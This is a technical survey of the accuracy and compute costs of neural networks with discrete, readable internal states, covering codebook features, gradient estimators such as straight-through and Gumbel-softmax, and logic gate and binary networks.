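# The performance cost of discrete, legible internal representations in neural networks

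## What a discrete, legible internal state is, and how its cost is measured

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are its activations, or internal state. Both are normally continuous, so an activation can be 0.31 or 0.312, and the difference may matter. Continuity makes networks trainable, because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, but it also makes them hard to read, because people can't interpret a list of several thousand decimals. Some researchers have therefore built networks whose internal states come from a small, fixed set of values,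 which should make them easier to inspect. These networks usually perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, but researchers still disagree about how much worse, and whether the difference makes readable networks uncompetitive.

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in a layer's output is roughly a neuron, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, a measure of the network's errors. For a language model, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 2.41 means that the model typically gave the right token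 a probability of about 9%.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last token's final vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream.

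### Superposition

Many neurons stand for more than one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, which means that the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has neurons.

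This is possible because a feature can be a direction in the space of activations instead of a single neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for a great many nearly perpendicular ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours appear faintly active too.

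In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze the smallest possible case, two features stored in one number. Each feature is on with probability *p*, and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is on, and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel to zero, which happens with probability *p*². If each feature is on 1% of the time, that is one input in 10,000, so storing rare features this way loses little information. But a linear formula applied to the stored number explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

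A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as feature directions overlapping while some decoder can still recover each feature.

Some evidence suggests that superposition helps ordinary models perform well. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. They found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and in their toy model, networks with more superposition had lower loss at the same width. If that carries over, a design that represents every feature without overlap needs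 more space or must drop some features. The evidence from real models mainly concerns how they represent tokens at the output, so it is weaker for intermediate layers.

### Discrete, sparse and legible

People often confuse discrete weights, discrete activations, sparse activations and legible activations, but a model can have any one of them without the others.

Discrete here means limited to a deliberately small set of values, such as on and off, or one code out of 10,000. Without the restriction to a small set, every number in a computer would count as discrete, since a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. A network can have discrete weights and continuous activations. *Ternary Vision Encoders Without the Straight-Through Estimator* (2026) describes an image model with three-valued weights. Multiplying continuous inputs by −1, 0 or 1 and adding the results still gives a continuous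 number, so rounding the weights does not by itself make the internal state easier to read.

Discrete activations need not be legible either. After training, each neuron in a differentiable logic gate network is a Boolean function of two inputs, such as AND or XOR, and outputs a 0 or a 1. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, describes these networks as attractive because they compute efficiently. Nothing in the training encourages a gate to represent a concept. Even models designed to be legible can have discrete states that are hard to interpret. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, made each chosen layer of a language model select a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. Many codes had a clear meaning, but some activated with no pattern that the researchers could discern.

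A sparse set of weights or activations is mostly zeros. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which, at the extreme, about one weight in 1,000 and one activation in four were non-zero. The non-zero activations could take any value, so the internal state was sparse but continuous. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, runs only some blocks of the network on each token, but nearly all the weights in those blocks are non-zero, and Gao and colleagues count such models as dense.

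The other three properties are meant to make a state legible. A state is legible if a person, or a model acting for one, can say what it stands for and predict what changing it does. Continuous states can be legible too. In a model that Gao and colleagues studied, the size of one channel's activation tracks how deeply a list is nested, and the model computes it as an average over the preceding text. From this they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close its brackets wrongly, and it did. Other channels, whose activations grow steadily through a text so that attention favours recent tokens, are easy to understand but have no sensible on-or-off version.

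Discrete states are useful mainly because they leave less to explain. If a feature's strength varies, a full account has to cover how strongly it fires as well as when. Tamkin and colleagues mention an old worry that neurons can carry information in weak activations that an interpreter would ignore. A code is either chosen or not, so it has no weak activations.

The line between discrete and continuous is also blurrier than the definitions suggest. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) gives the example of the sigmoid function, whose output is graded when its input is near zero and almost binary when the input is large in either direction. An ordinary network can therefore learn switches where they help. Boleda cites a translation model in which altering a single neuron changed a French verb from the past tense to the present. A discrete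 design imposes switches everywhere, so notable losses in performance are likely where the material is graded, as with shades of word meaning.

### Channel capacity

A layer that must choose from a finite list can pass on only so much. Its channel capacity is the largest number of bits it can transmit in one step. If the layer picks *k* different codes from a codebook of *C*, and their order does not matter, the number of possible outputs is "*C* choose *k*", and the capacity is

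$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

rounded up to a whole bit. For one code out of 10,000 this is log₂ 10,000, about 13.3, hence 14 bits. Tamkin and colleagues give these figures:

| What the layer passes on | Bits per step | Share of the 16-bit vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 | 0.09% |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 | 0.6% |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 | 4.9% |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each | 4,096 | 25% |
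| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each | 16,384 | 100% |

The comparison overstates how much a codebook restricts information. The 16,384 bits describe the storage format, 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, and no one assumes that a network uses every bit. As Shi and colleagues note, a continuous vector has no definite capacity until someone states how finely its values can be told apart, and noise makes the last few bits of each number useless. The limit also applies only to one codebook at one token. Tamkin and colleagues applied codebooks to what the attention heads or MLPs add to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself, so it accumulates the contributions of many codebooks.

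A codebook can also carry much less information than its capacity. In one small model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on strings of digits, the first MLP codebook had 10,000 codes but used only 11 of them on the test data, so it carried at most 3.5 bits.

### Measures of cost

The simplest measure of the cost is the loss gap, the difference in loss between the readable model and an ordinary one. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text with codebooks on its attention heads, using eight codes at a time, and got a loss of 2.74. The same model fine-tuned without codebooks got 2.41, a gap of 0.33. For the comparison to be fair, the ordinary model must have had the same fine-tuning. On a dataset of children's stories, the codebook model's loss was 1.66, which is lower than the original model's 1.82 but higher than the 1.57 that the original reached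 after the same fine-tuning.

A gap of 0.33 is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to find the size of the ordinary model that performs equally well. An ordinary 160-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text, reached 2.72. The codebooks therefore hurt performance slightly more than shrinking the model from 410 million parameters to 160 million.

The compute multiplier is how many times more training compute a design needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary model. *LeRoPE* (2026), which changes how transformers encode word order, shows how to calculate it. The researchers train ordinary models at several compute budgets, draw a curve through their final losses, and find the budget at which the curve reaches the modified model's loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares training algorithms in the same way. Both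 papers report the multiplier as a saving because their methods need less compute than the baseline, whereas readable designs usually need more. The method requires a curve, so testing a readable design at only one or two sizes gives a rough figure.

Slowdown in use is separate from training compute, since a model that takes little compute to train can still run slowly, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its block-multiplying circuits and about 60 trillion on its other circuits.

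Finally, some networks train with soft, continuous values and switch to hard, discrete ones at the end. The performance they lose at the switch is the discretisation gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) and *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) both measure it as the difference in performance between the soft and discrete versions of a logic gate network. *Ternary Vision Encoders* warns that a soft model can train well while its discrete version does not improve with it, and that the training curve will not show this. Its remedy includes running the discrete version every fourth step and penalising disagreement between the two versions. A small discretisation gap does not guarantee a good network. The codebook models use discrete codes from the start of fine-tuning, so they have no discretisation gap, but they still have a loss gap.

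### From loss to compute

Small differences in loss can stand for large differences in compute. Researchers often describe the loss of a family of models by a scaling law of the form

$$L = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

where *C* is now the training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute removes (text is partly unpredictable), and the second term is the reducible loss. Suppose that *a* is 0.05 and that a readable design has a reducible loss 5% higher than an ordinary model trained with the same compute. To win back the 5%, the design needs more compute by a factor of

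$$1.05^{1/a} = 1.05^{20} \approx 2.7.$$

This number is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. With the same exponent, a 1% excess corresponds to a factor of 1.2 and a 10% excess to a factor of 6.7.

The factor depends heavily on *a*. The value 0.05 is close to the 0.054 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), but that formula has no floor term, so its exponent describes the whole loss. If half of the loss is floor, the reducible half has to fall about twice as fast to produce the same overall trend, which puts *a* nearer 0.1 and lowers the factor to 1.6. So 2.7 is probably a high estimate for a 5% excess in reducible loss.

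How the multiplier changes as models grow arguably matters more than its value at any one size. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if two designs share the same floor and exponents, the multiplier is the same at every scale. Its own design needed 1.13 to 1.29 times less compute than a mixture-of-experts transformer, with no trend over four scales. A readable design with a constant multiplier of 2.7 would always need 2.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss, but that ratio would not grow with scale. A design with a worse exponent would fall further behind as it grew, and one with a higher floor could never reach losses below that floor, however much compute it used.

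### Too little information, or training that fails

A readable network can lose performance because its restricted state carries too little information for the task, or because training fails to find a good discrete solution that exists. Letting the state carry more information fixes the first problem but may make the state less legible. A better training algorithm might fix the second while leaving the state just as readable.

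Gerlach's analysis of logic gate networks separates two sources of lost performance exactly. The difference between the best possible soft network and the best possible discrete one is due to discreteness itself, and no training method can remove it. The difference between the best possible discrete network and the one that training produces is a failure of search. Gerlach proves that even if a soft network is the best of its kind and each gate puts almost all its probability on one option, rounding each gate to that option can still give a discrete network well short of the best one. Nobody can compute the best possible network of either kind at a realistic size, so experiments have to estimate the two differences indirectly.

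One approach is to widen the channel and measure how much the gap shrinks. When Tamkin and colleagues set the attention codebooks in their Wikipedia model to select 64 codes instead of 8, the loss fell from 2.74 to 2.55, closing more than half of the gap. Another approach is to keep the channel fixed and change the training. With the same kind of codebooks, the Wikipedia model predicted 46.2% of tokens correctly when fine-tuning began from an ordinary trained model, and 38.5% when it began from random weights. Capacity cannot explain that difference, because the bottleneck was the same. Some of it may come from the extra training the ordinary model had already received, and the researchers did not tune each variant exhaustively.

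Widening the channel doesn't isolate the effect of capacity either. Tamkin and colleagues found that many codes were unused by the end of training, yet models that started with fewer codes did worse. The unused codes carried no information in the finished network, so they must have helped during training.

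## Training through a step that has no gradient, 1992 to 2026

Gradient descent improves a network by working out, for each weight, whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation, the standard method, starts from the loss and multiplies together the slopes of all the operations between the loss and the weight. A step function outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. A single zero slope makes the whole product zero, so every weight that affects the loss only through the step gets a gradient of zero, however high the loss is.

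A step function blocks gradient-based training because it is flat on either side of the jump. ReLU also has a sharp corner, but networks of ReLUs train well because the function has a slope of 1 for every positive input. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) point out in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that changing *N* weights one at a time to measure their effects takes about *N* times as much computation as backpropagation. That makes trial and error impractical for a large language model, which has billions of weights.

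Researchers usually start by making the step random. The unit outputs 1 with a probability *t* that rises smoothly with its input, instead of outputting 1 whenever the input passes a threshold. The loss on any single run still jumps, but the average loss over many runs changes smoothly with *t*, so it has a gradient. Computing that gradient exactly requires averaging over every combination of outputs, and 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Researchers therefore estimate it from a few random runs. An estimate can be wrong on average (bias) or vary widely around its average (variance). Averaging over more runs reduces the variance but not the bias.

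### A coin flip with a known answer

One unit is enough to show how the main estimators differ. Let *b* be a coin flip that equals 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (*b* − 0.45)². Heads costs 0.55² = 0.3025 and tails costs 0.45² = 0.2025, so the average loss is

$$0.3025\,t + 0.2025\,(1-t) = 0.2025 + 0.10\,t.$$

The exact gradient is 0.10 for every *t*. The best coin has *t* = 0 and always lands tails.

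In 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator, which needs only the value of the loss and none of its slopes. Write *f*(*b*) for the loss and *p*(*b*) for the probability of each outcome. Since the derivative of *p* equals *p* times the derivative of log *p*, the gradient of an average is itself an average:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_b p(b)\,f(b) = \sum_b p(b)\,f(b)\,\frac{d\log p(b)}{dt}.$$

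To estimate the gradient, one can flip the coin and multiply the loss by the derivative of log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the side that came up. This derivative is 1/*t* for heads and −1/(1 − *t*) for tails. At *t* = 0.5 the estimate is 0.605 after heads and −0.405 after tails. These average to 0.10, which is the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased. Bengio and colleagues prove that it is also unbiased for a unit that outputs *b* = 1 with probability sigmoid(*a*) and *b* = 0 otherwise, where *a* is the unit's input. The estimate of the gradient with respect to *a* is then (*b* − sigmoid(*a*)) times the loss.

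The problem is that individual estimates vary widely. Half of all flips push *t* in the wrong direction, and the standard deviation is 0.505, five times the gradient. Averaging about 100 flips reduces the typical error to half the gradient. The variation is much greater in larger networks, because REINFORCE multiplies each unit's term by the loss of the whole network. With 1,000 such coins whose losses add up, the total loss is about 252, and each coin's estimate is near +505 or −505, although the true gradient is still 0.10.

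The standard remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the loss before multiplying. This leaves the average unchanged, because the derivative of log *p* averages to zero. For the single coin at *t* = 0.5, a baseline of 0.2525 makes both estimates exactly 0.10. With 1,000 coins, subtracting the average total loss lowers the standard deviation from 505 to about 3.2, but that is still 32 times the gradient, since each coin's estimate depends on how the other 999 landed. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) describes the estimator as unbiased but high in variance, and proposes training a biased estimator to predict it.

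### The straight-through estimator

Bengio and colleagues wanted to save computation by switching off parts of a network, and legibility did not come into it. They compared four kinds of solution. One was a unit that outputs √*p* with probability √*p* and 0 otherwise. It has ordinary gradients, but only because its non-zero output can take any value between 0 and 1. Another, much cruder, became a standard tool, and is the usual way to train binary networks and vector-quantised models. This straight-through estimator uses the hard 0 or 1 on the forward pass. On the backward pass it treats the output as if it had moved one-for-one with the probability, so the estimate is just the slope of the loss at the value that came up:

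$$f'(b) = 2(b - 0.45).$$

The estimate is 1.10 after heads and −0.90 after tails, with an average of 2(*t* − 0.45). At *t* = 0.5 the average is 0.10, which happens to be right. At *t* = 0.3 it is −0.30, which has the wrong sign, so gradient descent raises *t* when it should lower it. Training settles at *t* = 0.45, where the average loss is 0.2475 instead of 0.2025. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the bias but expected the estimate to have the right sign in a network with one layer of such units, and the coin is a counterexample.

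Training stops at 0.45 because the average gradient estimate equals the slope of (*t* − 0.45)², which would be the loss if the unit could output *t* itself. Straight-through training has therefore found the best continuous value, even though the unit can only output 0 or 1.

The exact gradient is the difference between two losses, *f*(1) − *f*(0). Straight-through replaces it with the slope of the loss at whichever value, 0 or 1, the unit sampled. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives the estimator this way, as a linear approximation to the difference. It adds that other authors use the same name for a rougher rule, which sets the slope of the step to 1 and ignores how the unit's probability depends on its input. Both versions depend on how the loss behaves between 0 and 1, even though the unit only outputs 0 or 1. For example, the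 losses (*b* − 0.45)² and 0.2025 + 0.10*b* are equal at *b* = 0 and at *b* = 1, but straight-through gives the exact gradient on every sample only for the linear one.

*MuProp* (2015), which proposes a rival estimator, describes straight-through as biased but low in variance. For a single coin, the variance isn't low: at *t* = 0.5 the standard deviation is 1.0, about twice that of REINFORCE. Straight-through's advantage grows with the number of coins. When the losses of 1,000 coins are added together, the slope with respect to one coin doesn't depend on the other 999, so the standard deviation stays at 1.0. For REINFORCE it is 3.2 with a baseline and 505 without one. Such a crude rule has probably lasted because, in a large network, a steady but moderately wrong direction can be more useful than a correct but very noisy one.

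### Gumbel-softmax, control variates and ReinMax

In 2016 two groups independently proposed smoothing the choice itself. Jang, Gu and Poole called the method Gumbel-softmax, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh called it the Concrete distribution. To choose among several options with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, draw a random number *g* for each option from the Gumbel distribution (take *u* at random between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log *u*)). Then pick the option with the largest log π + *g*. This selects each option with exactly its own probability, and the randomness no longer depends on the weights. Picking the largest is still a step, however, so the method replaces it with a softmax, which gives every option a share:

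$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature τ sets how even the shares are. At a low temperature, one option gets nearly the whole share, and at a high temperature, *y* is a blend of the options. Backpropagation works normally because *y* is continuous.

The gradient is now correct for a slightly different problem, in which the coin may land partway between heads and tails. At τ = 1 and *t* = 0.5, the average estimate is 0.067 instead of 0.10, with a standard deviation of only 0.28. At *t* = 0.3 the average is about −0.05, again with the wrong sign, and training settles near *t* = 0.38. Lowering the temperature below τ = 0.1 gives the average the right sign for every *t*. But the variance at *t* = 0.5 grows roughly as 0.14/τ, so the estimates become noisy again. A common hybrid, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, makes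 the hard choice on the forward pass and uses the soft formula only to compute the gradient.

Other researchers kept REINFORCE's lack of bias and worked on its noise. A control variate is a more flexible baseline: one subtracts a quantity that moves with the loss and adds its gradient back separately. *MuProp* backpropagates through a version of the network in which each unit outputs its average, and corrects what that misses with a REINFORCE term. It reports significantly better results than straight-through on certain tasks. REBAR (2017) uses the Gumbel-softmax loss as its control variate, and RELAX (2017) trains a network to supply one. Both have the form

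$$\big[f(b) - c(\tilde z)\big]\frac{d\log p(b)}{dt} + \frac{d\,c(z)}{dt} - \frac{d\,c(\tilde z)}{dt},$$

where *c* is the control variate, *z* is a soft sample and *z̃* is a second soft sample drawn to agree with *b*. The terms in *c* cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased whatever *c* is, and the variance depends on how closely *c* follows the loss. The price is extra computation at every step.

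ReinMax (2023) returns to straight-through and improves the approximation. Straight-through weights the slope at heads by *t* and the slope at tails by 1 − *t*. ReinMax gives the two ends equal weight by returning *f*′(1)/(2*t*) after heads and *f*′(0)/(2(1 − *t*)) after tails. For the coin that averages to half of 1.10 − 0.90, or 0.10, at every *t*. The result is exact only because the loss is quadratic, and other losses leave some bias. This is how the methods compare for a single flip:

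| Estimator | Average at *t* = 0.5 | Standard deviation at *t* = 0.5 | Average at *t* = 0.3 | Where training settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact gradient | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | *t* = 0 |
| Score function, no baseline | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.10 | *t* = 0 |
| Straight-through | 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.30 | *t* = 0.45 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.067 | 0.28 | −0.05 | *t* ≈ 0.38 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 0.08 | *t* = 0 |
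| ReinMax | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | *t* = 0 |

In a full network, the choice of estimator can change accuracy by several points. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) compares estimators on networks whose units fire at random. When the hidden layer used the rough version of straight-through, test accuracy levelled off below about 93%, whatever estimator the output layer used. It exceeded 98% when the hidden layer used a different estimator and only the output layer used straight-through. Since the units were equally discrete in both cases, the gap of about five points came from the training method rather than from discreteness.

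### From a mixture of gates to one gate

Differentiable logic gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, are useful for measuring how much performance is lost in training, because the finished network consists entirely of discrete choices. Each neuron applies one of the 16 two-input Boolean functions to bits from the previous layer. In an image classifier, the last layer's neurons form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

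To make this trainable, Petersen and colleagues replaced each function with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. AND becomes *ab*, OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. During training, each neuron computes all 16 and outputs their weighted average, with weights given by a softmax over 16 trainable numbers. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

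This rounding can go wrong even in a single neuron. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a neuron with weight 0.4 on "output *A*", 0.3 on "output *B*" and 0.3 on "*A* or *B*". For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. But rounding turns the neuron into "output *A*", the gate with the largest weight, and its output for 01 changes from 0.6 to 0. This happens because the 16 functions overlap. Four numbers, one for each input pair, fully describe what a mixture does on binary inputs. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* replaces the 16 weights with a description without this redundancy, and the new networks converge in 8.5 times fewer training steps. The paper also attributes vanishing gradients to the redundancy, as well as the drop in accuracy when layers are added to the older networks.

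### Closing the discretisation gap

*Mind the Gap* reports the best-known attempt to train these networks as they will later run. It uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax. On each forward pass, every neuron adds Gumbel noise to its 16 weights and uses only the winning gate, while the backward pass uses the soft mixture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this cut the discretisation gap by 98% and reached the older method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster in wall-clock time, although each step took about 5% longer. It also left no neurons with weights about as evenly spread as at the start of training, compared with 49.81% of neurons in the older networks.

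In six-layer networks trained with the old method, rounding lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The drop was larger in deeper networks, so the new method matters most there.

*Mind the Gap* attributes much of the improvement to the noise. It proves that adding Gumbel noise to the weights is approximately equivalent to adding a penalty of π²/(12τ²) times the curvature of the loss. Training then favours flat regions, where a small change such as rounding does little harm. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, tested this explanation by training networks with a soft or a hard forward pass, each with and without noise, at five temperatures. This design separates the effect of the noise from that of the hard choice. The first two columns of figures below are for MNIST with black-and-white pixels, at the highest temperature, τ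 = 2. The last two are for CIFAR-10.

| Forward pass | Largest gap during training (points) | Final gap (points) | Accuracy at best temperature | Accuracy at worst temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft mixture | 24 | 0.6 | 58.2% | 50.7% |
| Soft mixture with noise | 40 | 2.1 | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| Hard choice | 0 | 0 | 58.1% | 50.9% |
| Hard choice with noise | 1.1 | 0.0 | 58.4% | 18.9% |

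Noise without a hard choice made the gap larger, and a hard choice without noise removed it completely. This is strong evidence against noise as the main cause, at least for these networks. Kim's explanation is that a soft neuron can lower the loss with a blend of gates, none of which works well alone, so it does worse when rounding leaves only one. A neuron that has to choose one gate on every forward pass can't rely on a blend.

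But the gap probably matters less than the attention it gets would imply, since every method reaches between 58.0% and 58.4% accuracy at its best temperature. Hard choices made training faster and the result easier to predict, but hardly changed the network's final accuracy.

Kim also found that hard choices with noise collapse at low temperatures, because the gradient goes almost entirely to whichever gate the noise selected. *Mind the Gap* found no such collapse, and its networks reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10 even at τ = 0.05. They needed about 600,000 steps to get close to that figure, and Kim stopped at 60,000, so part of the collapse may be slow learning. Once the forward choice is hard, the temperature affects only the backward pass, so it can change during training without reopening the gap. Kim's remedy starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the neurons become more confident,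 which raised the worst CIFAR-10 result for noisy hard choices from 18.9% to 58.0%. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had earlier used a low temperature for the forward pass and a high one for the backward pass, and found that its networks then used the 16 gate types more evenly.

A hard forward pass does not correct a misleading slope, either. If the coin from the earlier example is replaced by a fixed rule that outputs 1 when *t* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the slope of −0.90 pushes *t* up while the output is 0, and the slope of 1.10 pushes it back down once the output is 1. The unit keeps flipping back and forth around 0.5 forever, even though the discretisation gap is zero.

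Another approach is to make the network discrete one layer at a time. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* describes a method that rounds and freezes the first layer once its weights settle, then lets the later layers adapt to its 0s and 1s before doing the same to the next layer. On CIFAR-10 this gave higher accuracy than Gumbel noise at every noise setting tried. It also made training 1.8 times faster once four layers were frozen, because frozen layers take little compute to run. Rounding every layer during training closed more of the gap but did not give the best final accuracy, probably because it left too little of the network free to learn.

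### When the likeliest gate is the wrong one

In September 2026, Gerlach used a simple construction to prove that rounding each neuron to its most likely gate can miss the best discrete network. Suppose the right output is 1, and the network adds up 100 neurons, each of which can be "always 0" or "always 1". Each neuron puts 99% of its weight on 0 and 1% on 1, so the soft total is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is correct. Picking the most likely gate sets all 100 neurons to 0, and the total becomes 0. Setting any one neuron to 1 would have given the right answer, but this can't be seen from any single neuron's weights. With more neurons, each puts a larger share of its weight on 0, and the error is still 1.

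Gerlach tried choosing gates by their effect on the loss instead of by their weight, using gradients to predict the effect of each of the 16 gates, but this failed. The predictions are reliable only for small changes, and the gates with the best predicted effect tended to be the ones that changed a neuron's output most. Restricting the choice to small changes seemed to help, but the benefit disappeared when Gerlach picked the gates on one half of the validation data and tested them on the other.

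The predictions did work for deciding when to freeze a neuron to its most likely gate. On a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), freezing neurons this way during training gave 66.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.63% for rounding all of them at the end. Freezing all the neurons at once, at the point where the gradual method began, gave 66.41%. So far, better timing has raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

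### From MNIST to ImageNet

Even with a perfect training rule, a gate network might have too little information to work with. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared gate networks with ordinary fully connected networks of three hidden layers, giving both binary inputs, on tasks with up to 2,000 classes. On a mixture of MNIST-like datasets with 67 classes, the best plain gate network reached 83.4% accuracy, the ordinary one 83.5%, and a convolutional gate network 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, the standard gate network reached 50.9% and the largest ordinary network 49.9%.

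Both CIFAR-10 scores are very low, possibly in part because the inputs were binary. Binary inputs lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The gate network scored 88.9% with soft gates and the original grey levels, and 78.4% with hard gates and pure black-and-white pixels. The medium-sized ordinary network, which has no gates to round, fell from 88.8% to 78.6% when its inputs were made binary. Nearly all of the gate network's ten-point loss therefore came from discarding the grey levels rather than from making the network discrete.

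ImageNet-32, a thousand-class collection of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, was harder. The gate networks came close to the ordinary one with up to 100 classes, but with more classes no setting matched it, and doubling the number of gates per layer made no significant difference. Brändle and colleagues suspect that the wiring limits performance. Each gate has two inputs, so an output neuron in a six-layer network can depend on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, while each image has 9,216. More layers would let each output depend on more of the image, but deeper gate networks have been hard to train.

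Better wiring has improved accuracy. In the original design, each gate's two inputs are chosen at random and stay fixed. In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025) let training choose among candidate connections and reached 98.45% on MNIST with only 8,000 gates. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* reports that its method for learning connections raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of 2.7 points across three network sizes. Combined with a convolutional design and gradual rounding, the method reached 72.56% on CIFAR-10 with 2.33 million neurons and 99.38% on MNIST with 520,000. Petersen's group has reported 86.29% on CIFAR-10, but according to *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, the larger models in that work include floating-point layers, so their internal states are not fully discrete.

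These are among the best results for fully Boolean networks, but they are still poor on photographs. Ordinary image networks passed 95% on CIFAR-10 about a decade ago. Several methods have almost eliminated the discretisation gap, so it explains little of the difference. Limited inputs and restrictive wiring explain some of the rest, and the failure to find good discrete networks may too, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Training also takes a lot of resources for the accuracy it achieves, because every gate needs 16 floating-point weights until it is rounded.

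### Whether a network of gates is legible

A four-line truth table completely describes each gate in a finished network, but it does not make the network legible. *Mind the Gap* gives as a reason for building networks out of Boolean operations that all computation on digital hardware reduces to them. The same fact is a reason to doubt that gates make a network easier to read, since a chip running an ordinary language model is also a network of gates, and knowing what each gate does doesn't show what the model is representing.

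The size of the circuits is part of the problem. In a six-layer network, one output neuron depends on at most 63 gates, counting itself, which a patient person could trace. But a ten-class network with 64,000 neurons in its last layer uses 6,400 of these outputs to score each class. The 72.56% network still contains 1.08 million operations after pruning. Training also does not push gates towards recognisable concepts, so a person can know exactly how a gate responds to its two inputs without knowing what either input means.

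Gates have the advantage of being exact. Fojcik and colleagues describe earlier work by Kresse and colleagues, who used SAT solvers (programs that decide whether any input can make a logical formula true) to prove that gate networks had certain fairness and robustness properties. Such a proof is a stronger guarantee than a test on examples, and it doesn't require interpreting the gates. Research on interpreting gate networks with learned wiring has been limited to networks of at most about 2,000 gates.

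## Binary and ternary networks, 2015 to 2026

The best fully Boolean networks classify about 73% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Binary neural networks, whose units also output only two values, do much better. *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet* (Guo, Bethge and colleagues, 2022) reports 93.6% for a binary network, against 94.8% for an ordinary network of the same basic design. Unlike fully Boolean networks, binary networks keep the usual architecture and round only some of its numbers.

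Researchers developed these networks to run image recognition on phones, and legibility was not among their aims. If weights and activations are all +1 or −1, the product of two of them is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so a chip can replace multiplication with a one-bit comparison and a count. A binary weight also takes up 1/32 of the memory of a 32-bit number. *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) measured a 58-fold speed-up for a single convolution on an ordinary processor, excluding memory access time. Because accuracy was the obstacle, researchers have spent a decade measuring how much accuracy is lost to rounding and looking for ways to reduce that loss.

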